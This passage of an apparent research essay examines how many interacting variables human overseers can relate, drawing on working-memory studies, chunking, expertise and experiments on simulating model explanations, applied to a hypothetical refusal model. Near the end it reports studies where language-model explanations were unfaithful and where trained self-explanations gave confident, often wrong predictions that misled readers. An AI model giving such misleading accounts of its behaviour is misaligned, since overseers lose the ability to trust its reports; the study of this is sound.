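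They tested it on 243 people, six of whom they later excluded. Each item showed six strings of four letters that followed a hidden rule and three strings that broke it, and participants had to write down the rule. In one binary item, the two middle letters matched each other but differed from the two outer ones, as in OEEO and LSSL. In one quaternary item, the first letter differed from the second, the third or both, and the third differed from the fourth. The second half of the test used the same rules with odd and even digits. Participants also took four memory tests.

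Memory did predict success, but less strongly as the relations became more complex. In the letter half, for example, scores on a digit-memory test correlated at 0.42 with success on binary relations, 0.37 on ternary and 0.30 on quaternary. The shared limit seemed to predict the opposite pattern.

One possible explanation is that very hard items correlate weakly with everything because almost everyone gets similar scores, a general problem that Birney and Beckmann warn about. This probably isn't the whole reason, since Chuderski and Chuderska found no departure from a normal distribution in any of their scores.

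They prefer an explanation from a computer model by Doumas, Hummel and Sandhofer. In that model, a person still learning a relation has to represent each role separately from the thing that fills it, so each variable takes two places in memory. Learning a binary relation takes four places, a ternary one six and a quaternary one eight. Even a binary relation would stretch many people, and a quaternary relation would exceed almost everyone's capacity, so they would have to rely on something else, such as knowledge they already have.

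If this is right, people can handle fewer variables when they have to discover how the variables combine than when they apply a relation they have already learned. The participants in the 2005 experiment knew what an interaction was and had a partly written description to work from. A researcher looking at unfamiliar features in a model may have neither advantage, so the bar-graph result could overstate how many variables they can handle.

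The results conflict with a 2011 study by Lewandowsky, which found that memory correlated about equally with learning concepts involving one, two or three features. Chuderski and Chuderska argue that people in that study could have learned which examples belonged to a concept without understanding the rule. Their own test avoided this by making people write the rule down, but it couldn't separate understanding a rule from being able to explain it.

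### How far storing and relating share a limit

In 2007, Halford, Cowan and Glenda Andrews proposed that memory and reasoning share a limit. The idea is attractive because both kinds of experiment give numbers near four, but similar numbers are weak evidence when researchers have some freedom in what they count. The bar graphs show that this freedom can easily change the result by one.

Correlations between people give mixed support. Storing and relating are clearly connected, but much of the variation in each is not shared with the other. *The Impact of Symmetry* cites a combined analysis of many studies that put the correlation between working memory and reasoning at only 0.47 after correcting for measurement error, which means they share about 22% of their variation (0.47 squared). Even the studies with the strongest correlations found that they share no more than half.

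Analogies should be a good test of a relational limit, because solving one means matching several relations at once. A Durham University thesis, *Analogical reasoning and working memory*, concluded that working memory affects performance on an analogy task, but that the effects of relational complexity were "not as evident as might have been supposed". One thesis on one task is only weak evidence against the theory, but it suggests that the steep drop at four-way interactions may not appear in every task that involves relations.

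### Why capacity might be so small

Explanations of the limit differ in what they imply about training, which matters if an organisation hopes to teach overseers to handle more variables. Most of these explanations were first developed for memory, so applying them to reasoning requires an extra assumption.

The simplest explanation for the limit is that working memory has a fixed number of slots and each holds one chunk. Even if this is right, estimates of the number depend on the method of measurement. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes five experiments that compared Cowan's four-unit model with a seven-unit model from Pascual-Leone, one of the 1998 critics. If the number of slots is fixed, training can only help people fit more into each slot, by making certain groups of items familiar enough to work as chunks. People should then improve on the material they practised but not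 at relating new variables.

Other psychologists think of capacity as a resource that people divide among items. Each added item shrinks the share for every item, so people remember all of them less precisely instead of forgetting some completely. If they are right, the number of variables people can handle depends on how accurate they need to be. An overseer might relate five features well enough to say whether a model becomes more or less likely to refuse, but only three well enough to say by how much. Training could teach people which variables should get most of the resource, but it wouldn't increase the total.

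Oberauer puts the limit on bindings, the links that people lost in his word-list experiments. Memory researchers often estimate capacity with the formula

$$K=N\frac{P-g}{1-g},$$

where $N$ is the number of items shown, $P$ is the proportion of correct answers and $g$ is the chance of guessing correctly. Oberauer calculated $K$ in two ways from his results. If people who forgot a word's position had no information left, they would guess among all the answers on the screen. If they had lost only the binding, they would still know which words were on the list and guess only among those. The binding assumption gave more consistent estimates of capacity across different sets of answers.

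He proposes that when bindings weaken, the memory of one item blends with the memories of others. He also argues that the limit on bindings restricts the complexity of the new relational structures people can build. That would link the memory and reasoning limits, but each of his two experiments had only 20 students and tested only memory. If he is right, people should be able to relate more variables when the variables are hard to confuse. Giving features very different names might then help more than general memory practice.

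Frankland, Webb and Cohen argue in *No Coincidence, George* that the limit is a side effect of people's ability to understand new situations by recombining familiar pieces. Someone who knows "red", "square" and "left", for example, can immediately represent a red square on the left. The codes for the pieces change slowly, over long experience, while the links between them change from moment to moment. Reusing the same codes lets people generalise quickly, but it restricts how many combinations they can represent at once.

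They model this with a Hopfield network, a kind of artificial neural network that stores patterns in its connections and can recover a whole pattern from part of it. Past a critical number of patterns, the network becomes much less likely to recover the right one. Their model reproduces the limits on short-term memory and on identifying tones, whose similarity Miller suspected was a coincidence. It also counts groups of up to about three objects almost perfectly. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) treats this as a case of a wider trade-off between processing capacity and sharing representations.

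Their account suggests that people could exceed the limit for familiar combinations of variables by developing dedicated codes for them. Those codes would be little use for other combinations, so a specialist could become very good at reasoning about one model's refusal behaviour without becoming better at relating variables in general.

In a more recent model, the obstacle is learning how to use working memory. Neuroscience News' *Brain's Working Memory Limits Tied to Learning, Not Just Capacity* describes a simulation by Aneri Soni and Michael Frank of the brain areas that control what enters working memory. The model had to remember which way each of several coloured blocks was pointing. With a mechanism for chunking, it learned to store similar colours together, such as blue and light blue. A version with plenty of storage but no chunking did worse because it failed to learn how to use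 the space.

Soni and Frank conclude that the limit is computational rather than anatomical. In their model, a dopamine-like signal strengthens chunking strategies that work, so training should help most when people get feedback on whether they have grouped things well. Storing blue and light blue together saves space but reduces precision, and an overseer who learned to group similar features would likewise lose some of the differences between them.

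*Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?* tested whether improving working memory improves reasoning. Training improved people's performance on working memory tasks but not on analogies. This is evidence against the idea that memory exercises will raise a general limit on how many variables people can relate. It doesn't settle which explanation is right, because all of them allow training to have narrow effects. It also doesn't show whether overseers would improve by practising the kind of problem they have to solve.

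## Working in steps, merging parts into chunks, and using paper

If training does little to raise the limit, people who face five or six interacting variables have to change the problem by splitting it into steps or merging some of the variables. Both methods can lead to the right answer, but each has drawbacks that matter as much to an overseer as the answer does.

### Splitting a task into steps

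Halford and colleagues illustrate segmentation, the splitting of a task into smaller steps, with an experiment in which young children got rules about coloured blocks, such as "red above green" and "green above blue". In one version, the children built the tower and could use one rule at a time, putting green on blue and then red on green. In the other, they had to say beforehand whether red or blue would be higher, so they had to combine both rules in one decision. Building was easier. The number of rules a child had to consider in a single decision accounted for most of the differences in performance, and after the experimenters controlled for this number, building had no significant advantage over predicting.

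Working in steps takes longer, and the person has to remember earlier results until they use them. This may be part of why people failed in the 2005 bar-graph experiment. Someone also has to find the steps first. In their reply to critics, *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips attribute the difficulty of the weekday puzzle to finding them. A solver can turn the puzzle into arithmetic only after seeing how it corresponds to an arithmetic problem, which requires understanding the structure of the whole puzzle.

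The original article concludes from this that people who can't represent the structure of a task can't devise a strategy for it and need someone to teach them one. Children partly work out for themselves how to count and order things, but they generally have to learn multi-digit addition from a teacher. Such teaching exists for only a small share of the tasks people face.

Taken literally, this would mean that nobody could find the steps for a problem with six interacting variables, which seems too strong. People carry general procedures from one problem to another, such as keeping a running total or holding everything constant except one factor, and they can try these before they see the whole structure. But a procedure found by trial and error may fail on the next case, and the person who found it may not know why it worked. Planning the steps is probably hardest for a researcher studying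 a newly discovered circuit with no ready-made procedure. An overseer can follow steps that the researcher has already worked out, but then has to trust the researcher to have chosen the right ones.

### Merging variables into chunks

For conceptual chunking, the recoding of several variables as one, Halford and colleagues use the example of velocity, which is distance divided by time:

$$v=\frac{s}{t}.$$

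The relation speed = distance / time has three variables, but a dial reduces it to one, the position of the pointer. A reading of 60 km/h fits a trip of 60 km in one hour and also a trip of 120 km in two hours. If each trip had taken half an hour longer, the first speed would have been 40 km/h and the second 48 km/h. Nobody can work out these new speeds from the pointer alone, because doing so requires the distance and time of each trip.

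People can still relate a chunk to other items or to other chunks, which lets them build up very complex ideas. Acceleration is the change in velocity divided by the time it takes, $a=(v_2-v_1)/t$, which has four variables if each velocity is already a chunk. Force is mass times acceleration, which has three. Written out in full, with a distance and a time for each velocity, the equation for force has seven variables. A physicist who has learned the chunks never needs to relate more than four variables at once.

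Merging parts sometimes loses no information. If Jenny is the mother in every mother-and-child pair under discussion, "Jenny is the mother of" can be one unit, because the mother never varies. More generally, merging is safe for a given decision if all cases that share a label share an outcome. A speed of 60 km/h is enough to decide whether a driver broke the speed limit, but not to work out how much fuel they used.

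The overseer of the refusal model might merge the professional and medical features into "clinical context". Suppose the model treats a professional outside a medical setting differently from a non-professional inside one. If the overseer gives both cases the same label, some predictions will be wrong, and the overseer won't be able to tell why from the label. The same risk applies to supernodes, the labelled groups of features in diagrams of a model's computation.

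People can unpack a chunk when they need what is inside. *Planning Following Stroke* analyses an example from the Tower of London, a relative of the Tower of Hanoi with coloured discs. A yellow disc lies on top of a white one on the left peg. The white disc has to go to the middle peg and the yellow one has to finish on the left peg, so the player must move yellow to the right peg, white to the middle peg, and yellow back to the left. With a disc and a peg for each move, the plan has six variables. The analysis reduces these to four by merging the discs in the first two moves into one variable and their destinations into another. The player can then unpack the merged part into two ordinary moves. This shows that four variables are enough for the plan, but not that players actually merge the discs.

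A useful chunk also takes time to learn, because the same parts have to go together consistently. Inventing a name for every combination of variables would not replace this learning. Halford and colleagues point out that choosing the right name for a new case would require processing the whole combination first, which is the load the names were meant to remove.

### Tracing a rule and grasping it

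Two possible rules for the refusal model show how much these methods can do. In the first, the model refuses exactly when an odd number of the six features are active. Write each feature $x_i$ as $-1$ if it is active and $+1$ if it isn't, and write the outcome $y$ as $-1$ for a refusal and $+1$ for an answer. The rule is then

$$y=x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6.$$

The rule is a pure six-way interaction, but an overseer can apply it with a running tally. In this example, the overseer checks a request for step-by-step instructions that mentions a weapon and comes from an adult professional in a medical setting.

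| Feature | Active? | Number active so far |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Yes | Odd |
| Fiction | No | Odd |
| Professional | Yes | Even |
| Medical setting | Yes | Odd |
| Young user | No | Odd |
| Step-by-step instructions | Yes | Even |

The final number is even, so the model answers. No row relates more than three things.

The second rule could be made by tossing a coin for each of the 64 combinations of features and writing the outcomes in a table. The overseer can look up the same request one feature at a time. The weapon feature is active, which leaves 32 rows. The fiction feature is inactive, which leaves 16, and the remaining features reduce these to 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each step again relates three things: the current rows, the next feature, and the smaller set of rows that remains. This works for any rule over any number of on/off features. The limit of four variables therefore doesn't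 prevent someone with a complete table and enough patience from tracing a rule.

The two rules differ when the overseer asks what would happen if something changed. Under the odd-number rule, the overseer can merge five of the features into a single variable, which records whether an odd or even number of them are active, and use it to work out which way switching the sixth will change the outcome. This relation has three variables, covers all 64 cases, and works for whichever feature the overseer asks about, so someone who knows it understands the rule.

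Under the coin-toss rule, the overseer can compare two rows of the table to find out what any particular change would do, but they can't get a general answer. A full account of the fiction feature alone would take 32 comparisons, and all six features would take $6\times32=192$. They could merge the other five features into a variable called "what fiction does here", but they would have to look up its value in the table each time, and it wouldn't help with questions about the weapon feature.

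For most such rules, a cleverer summary wouldn't help either. There are $2^{64}$ ways to fill in the table, and each takes 64 bits to write down. Any fixed code has only $2^{64}-1$ descriptions shorter than 64 bits, so at least one table has no shorter description. Fewer than one table in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) uses a similar contrast to define memorising and knowing. A system memorises if its description gets longer as it produces more outputs, and it knows if its description stays fixed while the number of outputs grows without bound. With 30 features, the table would have more than a billion rows, while the odd-number rule would still fit in a sentence. But someone could know the rule in Choi's sense without quite grasping it. They could keep the running tally perfectly for any number of features and never notice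 that switching any one of them reverses the result.

The coin-toss rule is an extreme case, and a trained model couldn't follow such a rule over many features. With 100 features, the table would have about $10^{30}$ rows, far more than a model can store, so whatever the model does must have a shorter description. But the only one available may be the model itself, with its billions of numbers. Many real rules probably fall between the two examples, perhaps as a simple pattern with a list of exceptions. Whether an overseer can understand one of these depends largely on whether someone finds chunks that keep the right distinctions.

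### What experts gain

Experts sometimes seem unaffected by the limits on memory. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) gave a master, a weaker but experienced player and a beginner five seconds to look at each chess position, then had them rebuild it from memory. The positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. On average the master put about 16 pieces in the right place, the experienced player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. Later experiments found that strong players have some advantage on random boards, but a much larger one on real positions.

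The master's advantage came partly from larger chunks, such as a chain of pawns or the usual arrangement of pieces around a castled king. Chase and Simon used pauses of two seconds or more to mark the boundaries between chunks. By this measure, the master's chunks averaged 2.5 pieces and the beginner's 1.9. The master also recalled more chunks than the beginner (7.7 versus 5.3), which Chase and Simon hadn't expected. They suggest that the master may have organised the chunks into something larger, or filled in some pieces from general knowledge of such positions.

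They also propose that a player holds only a label for each chunk in short-term memory and retrieves the pieces from long-term memory, taking a few tenths of a second for each one. If so, merging hinders experts much less than novices, because experts can retrieve a chunk's pieces and return to its label almost at once.

*Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) reports an even larger gain in a two-year study of a student known as S.F. An experimenter read out random digits at one per second, and S.F. repeated them in order. At first he managed about seven. On the fourth day he said he had reached his limit, but on the fifth he began to treat groups of digits as running times, which he knew well as a long-distance runner. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. After more than 250 hours of practice he could repeat about 80 digits.

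To test this explanation, Chase and Ericsson gave him sequences that he couldn't read as running times, and his span fell 20% below its average for the previous days. When every group could be a running time, it rose by 27%. His span for consonants was still about six after three months of practice with digits. He kept the digits in groups of three or four, and after he had trouble remembering the order of five groups, he never put more than four groups together. To remember more, he arranged the groups in a hierarchy. Chase and Ericsson conclude that his short-term capacity had not grown.

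One student is weak evidence about people in general, but a later experiment found a similar pattern with a smaller gain. Norris, Hall and Gathercole (2019), in *Can short-term memory be trained?*, divided 80 adults into four groups and gave one group up to 20 sessions of practice at recalling digits shown on a screen. That group's span rose by 18%, but there was no good evidence that they got better at recalling letters, or even spoken digits. With only 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

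*Memory behavior requires knowledge structures, not memory stores* takes a different view of S.F., arguing that his recall of 80 digits should have refuted any theory with a fixed short-term store. His unchanged span for consonants is hard to explain if a store had grown, but it is compatible with the paper's more radical suggestion that there is no such store and that memory always depends on what a person knows about the material. On either view, the skill wouldn't carry over to unfamiliar material.

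These feats are not evidence that experts can relate more variables. In their reply, Halford, Wilson and Phillips treat an ordered list as a set of pairs, each linking a position to an item. On this analysis, the relation is binary whether the list has eight digits or 80. Recalling a chess position is similar, since each piece goes with a square. *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory* (Delaney, 2018) describes a case that separates recall from reasoning. A woman with no experience of chess learned to memorise positions in 50 hours, but this only helped her put the pieces back, not play.

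In 1995 Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that experts in many fields develop long-term working memory, the skill of quickly storing information in long-term memory along with cues for retrieving it. Chess players, for example, need to reason about what they remember, and they lose little of their analysis when interrupted. Such a skill would make segmentation far more effective, because an expert could work through dozens of steps without losing the earlier results. Delaney warns that the theory is a verbal framework whose predictions are sometimes vague.

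According to a rival theory, chess players learn templates, which are large patterns of perhaps 12 pieces with open slots for the parts that vary. A player who recognises a template only has to think about the slots, which could reduce a position with many variables to one with three or four. But a familiar pattern can also mislead. Delaney cites an experiment in which the templates that chess masters recognised at the start seemed to constrain their later thinking.

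None of these studies measured how many variables an expert can relate in one step. The participants in the bar-graph experiment were experienced at reading interactions but still struggled with four factors. In *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?*, the trainees who got no better at analogies had raised their average digit span from 8.1 to 8.6. The evidence suggests that expertise improves storage and supplies better chunks, but there is little sign that it lets people relate more variables at once.

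### What paper and software can do

Paper can replace much of this skill. An overseer who writes down each partial result doesn't need S.F.'s memory, and one who keeps a list of what each label stands for can unpack a chunk without memorizing it. Notes also make long procedures safer, because someone else can check each line.

People seem to take in information a little at a time even when all of it is in front of them. Chase and Simon had the same three players copy chess positions that stayed in plain view, looking back as often as they liked. In positions from the middle of games, the master placed an average of 2.0 pieces per glance, the experienced player 2.8 and the beginner 2.0, although the master was faster. These averages don't measure capacity, because another glance took only a few seconds and the players had no reason to try to remember more at once.

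Some aids go further and remove the need for some of the relational reasoning. Once the children in the block experiment had built a tower, they could see that red was above blue and no longer had to combine the two rules. An overseer can likewise read a relation from a graph or diagram if someone has arranged it to make that relation visible, although reading it doesn't explain why the relation holds.

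Software can do this on a much larger scale. Suppose the overseer wants to know whether the refusal model ever answers a request that both mentions a weapon and demands step-by-step instructions. In the 64-row table, 16 rows fit that description, and a program can check them all. If the model refuses in every one, the overseer has learned a useful fact about only three variables (the weapon, the instructions and the refusal), and it holds whatever values the other four features take. This method works even for the coin-toss rule, which nobody can grasp as a whole.

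If the model answers in five of the 16 rows, the overseer still has to work out what those five have in common, and there may be no short description of it. The program could list the rows, test proposed descriptions and suggest new ones. But it would search only for what somebody had thought to look for, and an overseer who didn't suspect that weapons and instructions interact might never run the search.

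## What readers of model explanations can follow in experiments

Computer scientists have tested how well people can use explanations of AI models. Most of these experiments measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output by working through the model or its explanation by hand.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Zachary Lipton, 2016) gives the usual definition of a transparent model, which contains two different requirements. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Lipton then suggests that a person should be able to work through every calculation in a reasonable time, using the inputs and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training).

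Whether a person can step through a model's calculations depends mainly on the model's size. A person can step through the refusal rule made by tossing coins but can't contemplate all of it at once, so the two demands roughly correspond to tracing and grasping.

Lipton also splits simulatability into two subtypes based on size. One depends on the size of the whole model, and the other on how much calculation a single prediction takes. These can differ greatly in a decision tree, which is a flow chart of questions. A tree with ten yes/no questions on every path can contain $2^{10}-1=1{,}023$ questions, but a reader with one case answers only ten, and neither number measures how many variables interact.

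Later authors have kept both demands under one name. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) addresses size, pointing out that nobody could calculate a decision in their head from a very large number of simple rules. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) asks that a person be able to reason about the model as a whole. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) puts both demands in a single sentence. So a claim that people can simulate a model may mean only that they can do the arithmetic. Some researchers test more than that. For example, *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that asked people for a formula's output and also how the formula behaves as one variable changes.

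### Longer rules and new concepts

Some of the first controlled experiments asked about fictional aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people online and showed them rules that supposedly came from a machine learning system. Depending on the version, the rules described which foods an alien wanted in various situations or which medicines suited its symptoms. Participants saw some facts about the alien and a recommendation, and had to say whether the recommendation fitted the rules.

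The rules could also define new concepts. One set defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", so a reader who learned that the alien was coughing had to infer "windy" before using a later rule that depended on it.

Each extra line of rules added three to four seconds to the time people took. Each new concept added about eight seconds in the food version and five in the medical one, and each repetition of a term added about two seconds. These additions had little effect on accuracy.

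*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* reports a larger follow-up with 900 recruits and two more tasks. Besides checking a recommendation, people had to produce one and to say whether changing one fact about the alien would affect a given recommendation's correctness. Going from one new concept to five added about 20 seconds, and going from two lines to ten added about 10, so each concept added about six seconds and each line about one. Repeated terms had no reliable effect on time, and none of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy.

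The steady accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed and dropped anyone who failed the practice questions. Dropping them left 452 of the 600 people in the first study and only 367 of the 900 in the second, so the results describe people who had already shown that they could follow such rules.

Readers could check five new concepts one at a time, so following them need not exceed a limit of four variables. Longer times with the same accuracy are what we would expect if people split a task into steps within their capacity. The experiments are therefore consistent with the limit but don't show where it is.

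Naming a concept made people slower. In the follow-up, they were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the conditions each time than when the rules defined a term and referred back to it. The researchers had expected names to help. But a name adds a line to look up, and because every question was about a different alien, nobody could practise a concept until they could treat it as a single unit. An overseer who sees a labelled group of features for the first time may have the same trouble, but an expert who has used the label for months probably won't.

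The questions about changes were the hardest. In the experiments that varied length, the odds of answering them correctly were about a quarter of the odds of correctly producing a recommendation in the medical version, and under a fifth in the food version. The gap is more striking because a yes/no question about a change is much easier to guess than a recommendation. But participants could answer the questions about changes by applying the rules twice, once before the change and once after, so they may have made more mistakes because they had more to do.

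### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. People saw details of New York apartments and guessed what price a model would predict for each. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw its formula, while others saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for the ten typical apartments in the main test, so only the presentation differed.

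People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even worse than those who saw no formula. The formula was a weighted sum, so none of the eight features interacted. Anyone with paper could have multiplied each feature by its weight and added the results, and no step would have related more than three numbers. The failure with eight features is therefore evidence that people get overloaded or give up on the arithmetic, not that they can't relate eight variables.

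Seeing the formula also made people worse at catching a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it predicted far too high a price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula corrected this less than those who couldn't. The value of another bathroom depends on the number of bedrooms, but the model lacked this interaction, so readers had to think of a relation that wasn't in the explanation. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual layout, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. An interaction between two variables is well within anyone's capacity, so the readers' difficulty was in noticing it.

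People can carry out a calculation that gives better answers than their own judgement. In the apartment experiments, the formula predicted the sale prices of typical apartments better than the participants did, including those who could read it. This helps answer an objection to simulatability in *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which argues that a model people can simulate must be at human level or below, because otherwise nobody could follow its procedure. The objection is more plausible if simulating a model means contemplating all of it at once.

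### Errors after a change

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, had 1,000 people run three kinds of model by hand: decision trees, logistic regressions (which turn a weighted sum into a probability) and small neural networks. Participants first worked out the model's yes/no answer for one set of inputs, then said what the answer would be if one input changed. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. The results cover the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried.

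| Model | Correct at first | Correct after the change | Correct both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

With the neural network, people did better than chance on the original inputs but not after the change. This may be because the network's inputs interact. In a logistic regression, a given change to an input always shifts the sum by the same amount. The neural network's units replace any negative total with zero, so the effect of a change depends on what the other inputs contribute.

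In one of the networks, a participant had inputs of −85 and −17 and had to consider changing the first to −89. This change raises one unit's total from 16.42 to 17.26, and the unit passes on the whole increase. It lowers another unit's total from −112.91 to −118.19, but that unit outputs zero in both cases. Someone working out the effect of the first input has to find out which units have totals above zero, and that can depend on the second input as well.

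This is one of the few studies in which the models differed in how their inputs interact, but they also differed in how much arithmetic they required. Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs to run each model. For all three kinds of model, people took longer when there were more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. People also made more errors on decision trees with more operations, but there was no clear trend for logistic regressions or neural networks. Every neural network needed more operations than every logistic regression, so the experiment can't separate the effect of interactions from the effect of extra arithmetic. It also can't show much about large numbers of inputs, because the researchers dropped a planned version with ten and set the maximum at five after pilot participants took too long.

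### Why readable models stop at pairs

Model designers have mostly avoided the problem by choosing models with few interactions. A generalized additive model calculates a separate contribution from each feature and adds them up:

$$\text{prediction}=f_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_d(x_d).$$

Each $f$ can be any curve, so the model can capture patterns such as a risk that falls with age and then rises. A reader can study one curve at a time because its shape doesn't depend on the other features. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) gives this kind of model as an example of decomposability, Lipton's term for the property that each part of a model makes sense on its own.

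Reading a model's parts separately can reveal serious mistakes. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues (2015), in which a model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data, but only because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care could have sent patients with asthma home. If asthma has its own term in an additive model, a doctor can spot the problem without understanding the rest of it.

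A purely additive model can't represent interactions, so designers often add terms for pairs of features, written $f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$. A pair term fits on a page as a grid, with one feature along each side and colour showing the contribution. A three-way term needs a stack of grids. The number of possible terms also grows quickly. Eight features have eight separate curves, 28 pairs and 56 triples.

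The limit of four variables allows three-way terms as well as pairs, since a pair and its contribution make three variables and a three-way term and its contribution make four. The academics in the bar-graph experiment read three-way interactions quite accurately. Limited page space and the number of terms a reader has to get through therefore explain stopping at pairs better than the relational limit does.

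Pairwise models also help with features that interact with many others. Suppose fiction interacts separately with each of the other five features in the refusal model. Its effect still depends on all five, but the overseer can start with fiction's basic effect and add an adjustment for each of the other features that is active. That takes six numbers, while an unrestricted six-way interaction could take 32. If the model has interactions among three or more features, a pairwise summary would still be easy to read but would sometimes be wrong.

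Even a correct additive model can mislead readers about the world. Lipton notes that flu risk may appear to rise or fall with vaccination depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Readers can see how the model uses vaccination from that term alone, but they have to consider the other features to interpret the term.

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, tried to design additive explanations to suit the reader's memory. They counted each stretch of a curve between turning points as one visual chunk, so a curve with three turning points has four chunks. They gave straight-line relationships their own weights, estimated from how long people took to read and memorise the graphs. Their software then smoothed some curves, straightened others and removed features. After a study with 398 users, they concluded that it could lower the load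 on readers without reducing the model's accuracy, or raise accuracy without adding load. According to NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI*, the team also measured how well people applied what they had learned to new cases. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, also studied how properties of the curves, such as the number of kinks, affect the load readers perceive.

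COGAM's measure adds up the chunks in separate graphs, which makes sense for a model without interactions. It cannot account for the extra difficulty of relating two graphs.

### Predicting language models

In all these experiments the explanation was correct, because the researchers either showed people the actual model or stipulated that the system followed the rules shown. Language models usually explain their answers in ordinary text, which may not match what they compute. How closely it matches is called the explanation's faithfulness. Recent studies therefore test both whether readers can use an explanation and whether it is faithful enough to rely on.

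Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4, by then an old model, would answer a yes/no question after they had seen its answer to a similar one. The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanation, then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. A gain of two percentage points among 28 people is weak evidence for Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations help. The rise in confidence was much larger, and would be a problem for an overseer deciding when to investigate further.

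The participants' comments suggest why the gain was small. Explanations helped when they included a criterion that also applied to the new question, but often didn't when the new question changed a condition they hadn't covered. In one case, GPT-4's explanation was that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737 "if all conditions align", and a participant couldn't predict its answer once the conditions changed. Even a reader who could relate ten variables would have had the same trouble, because the explanation left out how the changed condition affected the answer.

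How well explanations work also depends on the task. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people checked whether GPT-4 Turbo behaved on new inputs as its explanations implied. For news summaries, 81% to 89% of the expected items appeared, but for medical suggestions only 51% to 59% did. Medical advice can depend heavily on small differences in symptoms, so interactions may partly explain the gap. The study can't confirm this, because the annotators checked each item separately.

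*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) reports the clearest case of readers failing to follow a model's explanation. The researchers took the step-by-step text that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote while solving simple maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and checked whether the model then wrote something different at a later point. Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about which of four sentences had this effect when deleted. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

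Each question was about how one sentence affected another, so the relational limit can't easily explain the result. In one example, the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" mattered, and the sentence stating the numbers in the problem did not. People reasonably looked for the sentence with the relevant facts. The test may exaggerate readers' difficulty, though, because deleting a sentence could change what the model writes next without changing how it solves the problem.

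In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people described a model's reasoning text as too long and repetitive, and said they struggled to connect premises to conclusions when the model branched off or corrected itself. These difficulties resemble the overload in the apartment experiments, but the interviews didn't measure how many steps people could follow.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) replaced the human readers with five AI models of different strengths, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. Ordinary explanations from two Qwen models didn't help any of these readers predict what the Qwen models would do. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weak readers but misled the strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

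The newer studies confirm only part of the older pattern. People still find it hard to predict what happens after a change, and too much detail still overwhelms them. But readers of the alien rules could maintain their accuracy by taking more time. Extra time helps much less when the explanation leaves out or misstates what matters.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments varied the number of interacting features while keeping everything else the same. The follow-up with the alien rules varied the number of lines and concepts in the rules, but every question gave readers three facts about the alien and required them to combine all three.

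A direct test could match its conditions the way the bar-graph experiment did. For features that are on or off, eight tables of two-way interactions have 32 rows in total, as do four tables of three-way interactions and two tables of four-way interactions. If each feature appears in only one table, the three sets have 16, 12 and 8 features respectively. Worse performance on the four-way tables then couldn't be due to more rows or more features.

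The questions would have to ask about general effects, such as when fiction makes refusal more likely, because anyone can look up a single row. Half the participants could have paper and unlimited time, which would help separate trouble relating the features from trouble remembering partial results.

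## How many interacting parts explanations of language models contain

To test the argument's second premise, we have to find out whether safety-relevant facts about real models ever depend on more than about four variables acting jointly.

Three quantities are easy to confuse. Size is the total number of parts, or nodes, in an explanation. Fan-in is the number of inputs that feed one node. Interaction order is the number of inputs whose effects depend on one another. Only interaction order bears directly on the relational limit.

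### Why many inputs need not interact

Suppose a node has three inputs, with values 2, 3 and 4, and either adds or multiplies them. Raising the first input from 2 to 3 adds 1 to the sum, whatever the other inputs are. It adds $3\times4=12$ to the product, but would add nothing if the second input were 0. The fan-in is three in both cases, but a reader can understand the sum one input at a time and has to consider all three together to understand the product.

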